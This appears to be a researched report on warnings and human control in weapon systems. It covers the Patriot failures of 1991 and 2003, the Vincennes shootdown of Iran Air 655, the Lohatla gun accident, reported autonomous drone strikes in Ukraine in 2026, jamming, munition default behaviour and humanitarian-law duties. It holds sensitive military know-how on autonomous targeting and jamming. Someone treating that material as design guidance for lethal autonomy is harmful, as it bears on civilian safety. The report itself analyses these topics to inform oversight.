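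The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office (GAO) investigates the government for the US Congress. Its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a tiny error in the battery's clock that grew over time.

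Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The computer then processed only the echoes from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the time was wrong, the gate was in the wrong place and the computer found nothing there.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. Its registers held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost a small remainder. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.0000000954 seconds for each tenth of a second. After 100 hours the error was

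100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, and the figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, which would make the last figure about 575 metres. The difference doesn't change the conclusion, because the system could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours, and the Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

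Engineers had designed the Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to move after a few hours in one place. The battery at Dhahran was therefore being used far outside the conditions it was designed for. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. According to the office's officials, the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50 per cent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach that level after 20 hours (8 × 50 ÷ 20). GAO found that Army officials had not made this calculation from the data. They considered the Israeli case unusual and assumed that no other users ran their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

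The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The message did not define "very long", because the officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The Dhahran battery began its run of over 100 hours at about the time they sent the message. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

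"Restart every eight hours" would have been a usable warning. The computer could have displayed such a warning without detecting the clock error, because it was already counting the time since its last restart. With a written limit of 20 hours, it would have alerted the crew more than three days before the Scud arrived.

A restart would have corrected the clock, but it might not have saved the soldiers, because the Patriot could still have missed the Scud. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) notes a long dispute over how often Patriots hit Scuds in that war. GAO's report makes no formal recommendations, but it records the software correction and a later endurance test to check whether long running times caused other problems.

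### Three Patriot incidents in Iraq, 2003

A Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army was using Patriots in a largely automatic way against missiles.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired and killed both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

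The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its flight path matched the profile of one and it had not answered the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The board thought the profile was much too broad because it covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms.

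The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

The warning most likely to have saved the airmen was a cockpit alert that their IFF had failed. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the airmen could follow them only if they knew it had failed. Investigators found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any signal during the mission, so a cockpit warning might have come early enough for the crew to arrange a safer return. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a warning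 for every kind of IFF failure and a test of the IFF with a control authority after each take-off. The board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading, so a warning alone might not have been enough.

After the loss of the Tornado, Hawley writes, commanders had Patriot units keep their systems in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that somebody could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer who controlled the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Lieutenant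 Nathan White, died instantly.

The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten. The director needed an alert about the weapon's own settings, such as "automatic mode: launchers will fire when ready", with a request to confirm. An alert about the target would not have corrected the mistake. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews in both incidents did what they had been trained to do.

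In the third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US F-16, which bombed the battery's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Fighter pilots normally get a cockpit warning when a radar tracks them. If this pilot got one, it was accurate, but the pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed all three incidents. It found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It also criticised the Patriot's operating methods, displays and software, which suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq the system faced nine enemy missiles among about 41,000 friendly flights. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of occasions on which a unit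 could have misidentified a friendly aircraft. If there were 5 million, an error rate of one in a million would produce five false targets, compared with nine real ones.

### Hawley on training and trust

The board wanted to give operators more control through new software, displays and training. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, doubted that this would be enough. He argues that people are very poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. If a crew isn't trained to do so, the system is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

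A general's email to Hawley's laboratory described the Patriot crews' task as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley reports that the Army made this task harder after 1991 by using less experienced crews and shortening their training. The training consisted largely of rote drills, so crews were no better than the software at handling unusual situations. The system's record also encouraged crews to trust it. By Hawley's count, nine of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged in 2003 were enemy missiles, so a crew that believed every classification would usually have been right.

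*Patriot Wars* is a personal account with few figures, and its author, Hawley, has a settled view. But he gave the same warnings in a 1992 working paper, 11 years before the shootdowns. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later said the paper had predicted everything that happened.

After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before, and that operators moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

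During the war, after the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force took the more drastic step of barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This changed the default from firing to holding fire. Hawley points out that units facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to get that authorisation. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much the rule would have weakened the defence against them.

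### The airliner and USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which had some 290 people on board, over the Persian Gulf. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had wrong or missing information, the Vincennes crew had correct information on their consoles. The captain made the decision and turned the firing key, so this was not an autonomous attack. But the ship's Aegis combat system recorded nearly everything, which let investigators compare its data with what the crew reported. The table follows the timeline in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

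| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's data | What happened on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | The radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, climbing | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain decides to wait |
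| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, climbing | Reports of falling altitude follow within the minute |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing | The ship fires two missiles |

The mistake about the fighter began when an operator's equipment briefly picked up a military identification code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner transmitted a civilian code throughout its flight. The operator had selected it as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The equipment did not automatically follow a selected aircraft, and for almost 90 seconds it kept checking for codes near the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there had probably sent the military code.

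The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also fighting a gun battle with small Iranian boats, and his display was set to show the boats. At one point the ship turned so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. An officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

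The aircraft was climbing, but it was first reported to be descending only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Each operator's console could display the correct altitude, but the large screens that the commanders watched could not. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have seen the climb on the console in front of him, but he testified that he had no reason to doubt the people who reported a descent.

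Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the operator to fit the data to an expected attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, also thought that the operator might have mixed up range and altitude, or that others might have mistaken the range for an altitude. One crew member recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the ship's data showed that altitude only 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling.

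These findings show that having accurate information on board is not enough to prevent a wrong attack, though it might have been enough if the information had been in the right place. Fogarty recommended an option to display altitude on the large screens, and equipment that keeps listening for signals from the selected aircraft. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also proposed an "ascending" or "descending" label.

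Senior officers disagreed about whether the false altitude reports had affected the decision to fire. General Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft could still attack and this one had not answered repeated warnings. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data alone.

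The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its commander judged the aircraft harmless because of its course, its altitude of 11,000 feet, the absence of fighter radar signals and the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships. This suggests that a commander could reach the right decision from the available information. But the Sides was not in the gun battle, and the airliner was not flying towards it.

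A better screen also could not have explained why the airliner did not answer. The ship had sent its warnings on two emergency frequencies, one military and one civilian. Some addressed an "unidentified aircraft" and others an Iranian fighter, so the pilots might not have realised the warnings were meant for them even if they had been listening. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian emergency frequency. He recommended that warnings include the identification code the aircraft was transmitting.

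Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988, a British Airways flight followed another US warship's instruction to turn and almost collided with a second airliner.

### The Oerlikon gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla. It was one of eight guns in a line, 20 metres apart. Technicians had just finished repairing it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). The defence minister told parliament that the burst lasted one-eighth of a second. People generally need longer than that to press a button when a light comes on, so no alert during the burst could have helped.

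An earlier press account contradicts this. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) reports that the gun swung wildly and emptied its magazine, firing hundreds of shells while an officer tried to stop it. Guns of this type fire about 18 shells a second, so even 250 shells would take about 14 seconds. If the earlier account is right, an alert would still have been useless, because the officer already knew what was wrong and could not stop the gun.

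Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that a military board of inquiry had found a mechanical failure at a lever involved in switching the gun between hand and motor operation. Some people had suspected the software because the gun had a computer, but the board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence, according to Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*. Army Technology reported that an inspection found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type.

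If broken pins caused the accident, an inspection before loading could have given a useful warning. A physical stop, or a switch that cuts the firing circuit when the barrels leave the permitted sector, could have protected the other crews without anyone having to react. The minister's successor confirmed that the inquiry report was complete but did not release it. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* carried an opposition party's demand that it be published. Without the report, outsiders could not check what the gun's sensors had registered or what the inquiry had recommended.

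### When a warning could still have helped

The alerts failed in different ways, and the last good opportunity for a warning often came long before the moment of firing.

| Case | State of the alert | Last good opportunity | What people needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | Vague | Before the 20th hour of running | Restart the computer now |
| Tornado | Absent from the cockpit | Before the return flight | The IFF has failed |
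| F/A-18 | Absent at headquarters | Before the launchers became ready | The batteries are in automatic mode |
| Vincennes | Correct data, misread or not checked | 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire | The aircraft is climbing |
| Oerlikon | Too late in any form | Before the crew loaded the gun | A part may be broken |

The F-16 case is left out because the public accounts give too little detail about what its pilot saw. In most of the other cases, the important fact was a simple state of the equipment that engineers can check against written limits, such as a running time, a dead transmitter or a switch setting.

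These warnings look obvious partly because investigators know how each accident turned out. A Patriot battery has so many parts and settings that an alert for every unusual one would overwhelm the crew. On the Vincennes, the internal voice circuits were already so busy that people struggled to pass on information. Designers would need to rank conditions by how directly each could cause a wrong shot, with running time and firing mode near the top.

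The remedies can also conflict. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile. At Dhahran, the battery failed to fire at a Scud. A rule to hold fire whenever a detector reports a problem would have prevented the mistaken shots in 2003, if a detector had noticed the problems, but it would not have stopped the Scud.

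### What inquiries cannot show

Investigators often lack the records they need. The Patriots at Dhahran had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Vincennes recordings did not include what the captain and his main advisers had selected on their displays, and Iran did not supply the airliner's flight recorder. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. Its full report is classified.

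The first explanation of an accident may also be wrong. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that the Navy initially blamed the crew after the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. Later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software. The military has an interest in the outcome when it investigates itself. GAO's study of Dhahran is therefore especially valuable, because GAO is outside the Army and checked the software and calculations itself.

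A larger gap is that inquiries do not cover the accidents that warnings prevented, so they can show how warnings fail but not how often. If alerts stopped 95 of 100 mistaken attacks, investigators would examine the other five and find a failed alert each time. They would find the same if there had been only five mistaken attacks and the alerts had stopped none.

There is a little evidence of successful interventions. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriots nearly firing on friendly aircraft in 1991. The Register quotes an account in which a representative of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot!" If that stopped a wrong launch, investigators could learn from how he recognised the error and how many seconds remained. The public summaries from the Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board do not mention the episode. Armed forces could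 record every engagement that a crew cancels, including the alert that prompted the cancellation and the time left, and investigate a sample of them as thoroughly as they investigate deaths.

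## Battlefield reports on weapons without a reliable radio link

A crew can cancel an attack only if its order reaches the weapon. The captain of the Vincennes had his launchers on board, but a drone operator in Ukraine usually depends on a radio signal that the enemy is trying to block. Both sides in that war have tested drones that need no signal after launch. If the software on such a drone detects a problem, it cannot alert anyone.

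### How jamming breaks the link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a drone flying towards a jammer receives more and more noise and slightly less of the operator's signal. Suppose the circling munition's target has a jammer beside it, 11 kilometres from the operator, and every transmitter has the same power. When the munition is 1 kilometre from the target, the noise it receives is 100 times stronger than the operator's commands ((10 ÷ 1)²). At 100 metres, the noise is about 12,000 times stronger ((10.9 ÷ 0.1)²). The link is therefore worst in the last seconds of the attack, when an abort order would be most urgent.

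Jamming disrupts the munition's messages to the operator less than the operator's commands to the munition. The operator's receiver is about as far from the jammer as from the munition, so the noise and the munition's signal arrive at similar strength. An operator might therefore receive and understand an alert but be unable to stop the attack. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes can make the link more reliable, while hills between the operator and a low-flying drone weaken it.

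Armies have responded to unreliable radio links by letting weapons complete more of the attack alone. According to Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, earlier systems could already navigate, continue under jamming and finish a strike after a person had chosen the target. A weapon that selects its own target near the end of the flight also removes the check of having a person choose it.

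Operating a drone without a radio also has advantages. It saves weight and money, and it avoids transmissions, including alerts, that could reveal the drone to the enemy. Operators can instead control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise does not affect. The cable can carry alerts and abort orders, but it limits the drone's range and can break.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

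On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had controlled the drone, with no operator. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) describes the newspaper's evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

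The drone was a Molniya, one of about six flying together without transmitting radio signals. Investigators examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas and found video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found Jetson Orin computers, which the American company Nvidia makes for robots and sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia identified the model from the newspaper's photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The company said it did not sell the computers in Russia but could not track resales.

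Ukrainian officials said the computer's contents were not encrypted. Experts could see stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They could also see code that they said showed what kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. They concluded that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then looks for an object such as a propane tank and steers towards it.

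The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering by radio, but weaker evidence that the software chose a target. A drone that only flies to a fixed point could also carry a camera, a computer and terrain images, and would not be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The conclusion about target selection therefore depends mainly on the code, which the public knows only from Ukrainian descriptions. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that Ukrainian officials showed them, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

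A crash, rather than mistaken recognition, seems to have caused the deaths. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, says that the drone crashed into a wall and its remains killed the three civilians. A detector that compared propane tanks with training images would not have helped. A monitor like the F-16's ground-collision system might have predicted the crash, but if the drone had then cleared the building, it could have hit fuel tanks in a city. People had chosen the petrol station as the target, and no alert about the drone's condition would have corrected that choice.

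The published accounts do not establish whether the software had found a tank before the crash, whether it calculated a confidence score, or what it would have done if it had found nothing. They also give no sign of a timer or a way to disarm the warhead. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the July strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system.

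### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Its source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described a single test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area, switched to what he called "Terminator mode", then searched for targets and attacked them.

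The only limit Kokhanovskyy described was the area. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him telling the magazine that "everything that will be found there" would be dead. Under such an instruction, an unfamiliar object inside the area is still a target, so a detector of unfamiliar images would not prevent any attacks. A wounded soldier or a farmer would be in as much danger as a truck. The only condition left to check would be whether the drone was really inside the area.

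The drones sent back no video and had no link to an operator. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. They inferred the deaths from what they could see afterwards, which could not show what each drone had recognised. The accounts also do not explain how anyone ruled out other weapons, which is a real problem on a busy front line.

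Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the manufacturer, Kokhanovskyy, "confirmed" the killings, but he is the original source of the claim. A later article, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), says the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the subject, because he is building a system of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its current ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. But he would gain little by inventing a test that might embarrass his own government. The claim is credible enough to take seriously, though it rests on his account alone.

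His company has not repeated the test. An academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. That is possible, but the official prohibition would also explain why the company has not tried again.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged supply convoys and retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection between operator and munition, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

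The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously, or that one had malfunctioned. Its description of how the weapons were programmed does not establish which mode they were in during any particular attack.

### Wreckage, claims and missing logs

These incidents rest on different kinds of evidence, and none includes a public record of what the weapon's sensors registered.

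| Evidence | What it supports well | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | The parts on board and the lack of an antenna | The parts alone do not prove how a drone chose its target |
| A maker's claim | What the company intended and how it set up the test | The speaker may profit from the story, and nobody has confirmed it |
| Official statements | What a government is willing to assert | Governments at war publicise the enemy's conduct more readily than their own |
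| Logs and video | Nothing so far, since none are public | Without them, investigators cannot reconstruct the decision to attack |

Ukraine has published details of Russian autonomous drones, and a former Ukrainian defence minister has said that Ukrainian forces are testing their own in Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from these tests. But the drones may have no video link, and Russia controls the territory, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody died.

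Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, argues that no one can verify what a drone saw or targeted on a jammed mission, even after the strike. This is generally true of existing reports, but a drone could store its last images and detector scores on a protected chip, much as an airliner records a flight. The enemy usually finds the wreck, so designers have good reason to encrypt or destroy the record, and even an intact record may never reach an independent investigator.

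None of the accounts mentions a detector, an alert or a cancelled attack. They are evidence of what can happen when a weapon cannot warn its operator, but not of how often a warning would have prevented deaths.

### A false report that people caught

The false report about a Chinese ship, mentioned earlier as a possible case of automation bias, is a useful comparison, although it concerned intelligence and not a weapon. According to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), it circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and claimed that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

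*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts CNN's description of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like the product of normal analysis.

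Officials called off the boarding only after examining the underlying intelligence. CNN's account comes from four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment.

Officials caught the mistake without an automatic alert, by examining the material behind the finished report, and still had time to recall their forces. Once a munition with no link has been launched, its operators can neither examine the evidence it is using nor recall it. The formatting problem could also occur in a weapon, since a neat box labelled "tank" on a screen hides how weak the evidence for that label may be.

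### What the weapon does when nobody answers

Designers have to choose a default action for a weapon that cannot contact anyone. Each option creates some risk to civilians or the mission, and usually to both.

| Default action | Risk to civilians | Risk to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack and keep circling | A live warhead stays in the air and must eventually come down | An enemy can stop attacks with a jammer |
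| Return to the launch area | The munition may crash on the way with a live warhead | The return flight uses up search time, and the enemy may follow the munition to its crew |
| Disarm and come down | The falling munition can injure people, and a warhead that failed to disarm may explode later | The enemy may recover the hardware and software |
| Self-destruct | The blast and fragments can kill people below | The weapon is lost, even after a false alarm |
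| Continue the attack | The munition may hit the wrong target with nobody able to stop it | It may waste the munition on a decoy or hit friendly troops |

Reserving power for a return flight can substantially reduce search time. If the circling munition can fly for 30 minutes at 50 metres a second and its search area is 20 kilometres away, the outward flight takes almost 7 minutes, leaving about 23 minutes for searching if it doesn't return. Reserving power for the return cuts that to about 17 minutes. Many munitions also have no means of landing safely.

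Whether a munition should disarm or self-destruct depends on where it is. Exploding at a safe height may be better over empty fields, but over a town it would be safer to disarm and steer towards a crash site chosen before launch. Secrecy is one reason for armies to choose self-destruction. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and remained largely intact, so Ukrainian experts could study them. Self-destruction would have prevented this, and would also have destroyed any record of a fault.

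Armies have a reason to prefer a weapon that continues after losing its radio link, since one that stops would be useless against an enemy with a jammer. But the weapon's default action can be different when it also detects a problem. Suppose 100 munitions lose contact, and 10 of them are in conditions where they would attack the wrong thing. Their detectors flag 7 of those 10 but also raise false alarms on 9 of the other 90.

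| Rule after losing contact | Wrong attacks | Sound attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 10 | 0 |
| Always stop | 0 | 90 |
| Stop only if the detector fires | 3 | 9 |

A weapon that stops only when its detector raises an alarm keeps most of its military value and avoids most of the wrong attacks. The detector's threshold can also be more sensitive than one for alerting a person, because a false alarm wastes a munition or an opportunity but doesn't wear down an operator's attention. The detector missed the three remaining wrong attacks, and no operator is watching who could notice them. An enemy who learned what triggers the detector could also set it off deliberately to stop attacks.

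### Limits set before launch

Limits on area, time and targets reduce the situations in which the weapon would need to warn anyone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once a drone is jammed, people's liability depends only on what they entered before launch. Those inputs are also the last influence people have on the drone's safety.

Tighter limits on a munition's search area and time can greatly reduce the chance that civilian vehicles arrive during its search, and they require no detector, radio link or quick decision. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre at random, at an average rate of one an hour. If a munition searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour, an average of two vehicles will arrive during its search (4 × 0.5), and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. If it searches 1 square kilometre for ten minutes, the chance falls to about 15 per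 cent.

The calculation assumes that the area was empty of civilians at the start. Somebody has to check this, and the longer the delay between the check and the start of the search, the more time another vehicle has to arrive. In the Bakhmut test, piloted drones inspected the area after the attack. A similar flight shortly before the attack could have shown whether civilians were present while there was still time to cancel.

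A time limit is easier to enforce than an area limit because a clock can end a search without any outside signal. An area limit depends on knowing the weapon's position, which an enemy can falsify. A weapon can check its position without satellites by using stored terrain images like those in the Russian drones, but the images may not match the ground well after snow or heavy shelling. A target limit depends on recognizing targets, so it can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the rest of the software.

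Limits also have to cover the route to the target. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators had apparently specified both a place and a type of target, a narrower instruction than in the Bakhmut test, but the drone hit a building before it reached either. A limit drawn only around the propane tanks would not have protected people along the route.

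## Humanitarian law: what an alert obliges people to do

Limits on area, time and targets also help a commander comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules that restrict how parties to an armed conflict may fight. IHL contains no rule about alerts, so people's duties when one arrives come from three general principles. Distinction means they may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires them to take practical steps to avoid that harm or keep it small.

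### The rules and the states they bind

The most detailed version of these principles is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies Articles 51 and 57 as particularly relevant to autonomous weapons. The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has not. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe they must, also binds states that have not joined. The table lists each article with the number of the corresponding rule in the ICRC's study of customary law.

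| Article | Duty | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | 15 |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | 16 |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm | 17 |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not launch an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm | 14 and 18 |
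| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful | 19 |
| 51(4) | Do not attack without distinguishing between military objectives and civilians | 11 to 13 |
| 36 | Review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | None |

Article 36 is the exception. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), states outside the Protocol have no customary duty to review new weapons, although many states consider reviews good practice. The United States carries them out under its own policy.

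"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duty to verify targets therefore requires feasible effort rather than a correct result. Sari (2026), a professor of international law, recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the states negotiating the Protocol rejected an absolute duty to identify every target correctly. An operator who did everything feasible and still hit a farm trailer has not necessarily broken the rule.

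The duty of constant care is the broadest, because it also covers movements before an attack. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the lawyers Jenks and Liivoja, who argue that an autonomous drone outside combat should not crash into civilian objects when its communication link fails. The same reasoning would apply to a munition that hits a building on the way to its target, as the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently did.

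### Verification and doubt

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such an object, and confirming that the weapon is about to hit the right one. An alert about unfamiliar data mainly concerns reliability. When the snow detector raises an alert, the operator learns that the munition's classification of an object as a tank deserves less trust than its test results suggested.

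States disagree about how much doubt is too much. Suppose that 60 of every 100 "tank" identifications over snow are correct. Sari compares several national standards, and they would treat this figure differently:

- Norway permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, a test that 60 per cent would pass.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty, which 60 per cent can hardly provide.
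- The United Kingdom gives a possible civilian target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". A 40 per cent chance of error would probably qualify.
- The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith and excludes "mere speculation". It is unclear which side of that line 60 per cent falls on.

A 1987 ICRC commentary is stricter than any of these, obliging an attacker with even slight doubt to seek more information. Many lawyers reject that as unrealistic, since intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the risk created by a mistake. An operator might then accept more doubt about a shape that seems to be aiming at nearby troops than about one parked beside a farmhouse.

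The operator using the munition over snow would not know the 60 per cent figure, because nobody tested the munition there. The alert gives the operator reason to doubt the confidence figure on the display but does not supply a better one. The operator then has to verify the target another way, such as by looking at the camera image or using a second drone. The law requires such a check whenever it is feasible. If no check is feasible, the operator cannot meet a standard of reasonable certainty and should stop the attack.

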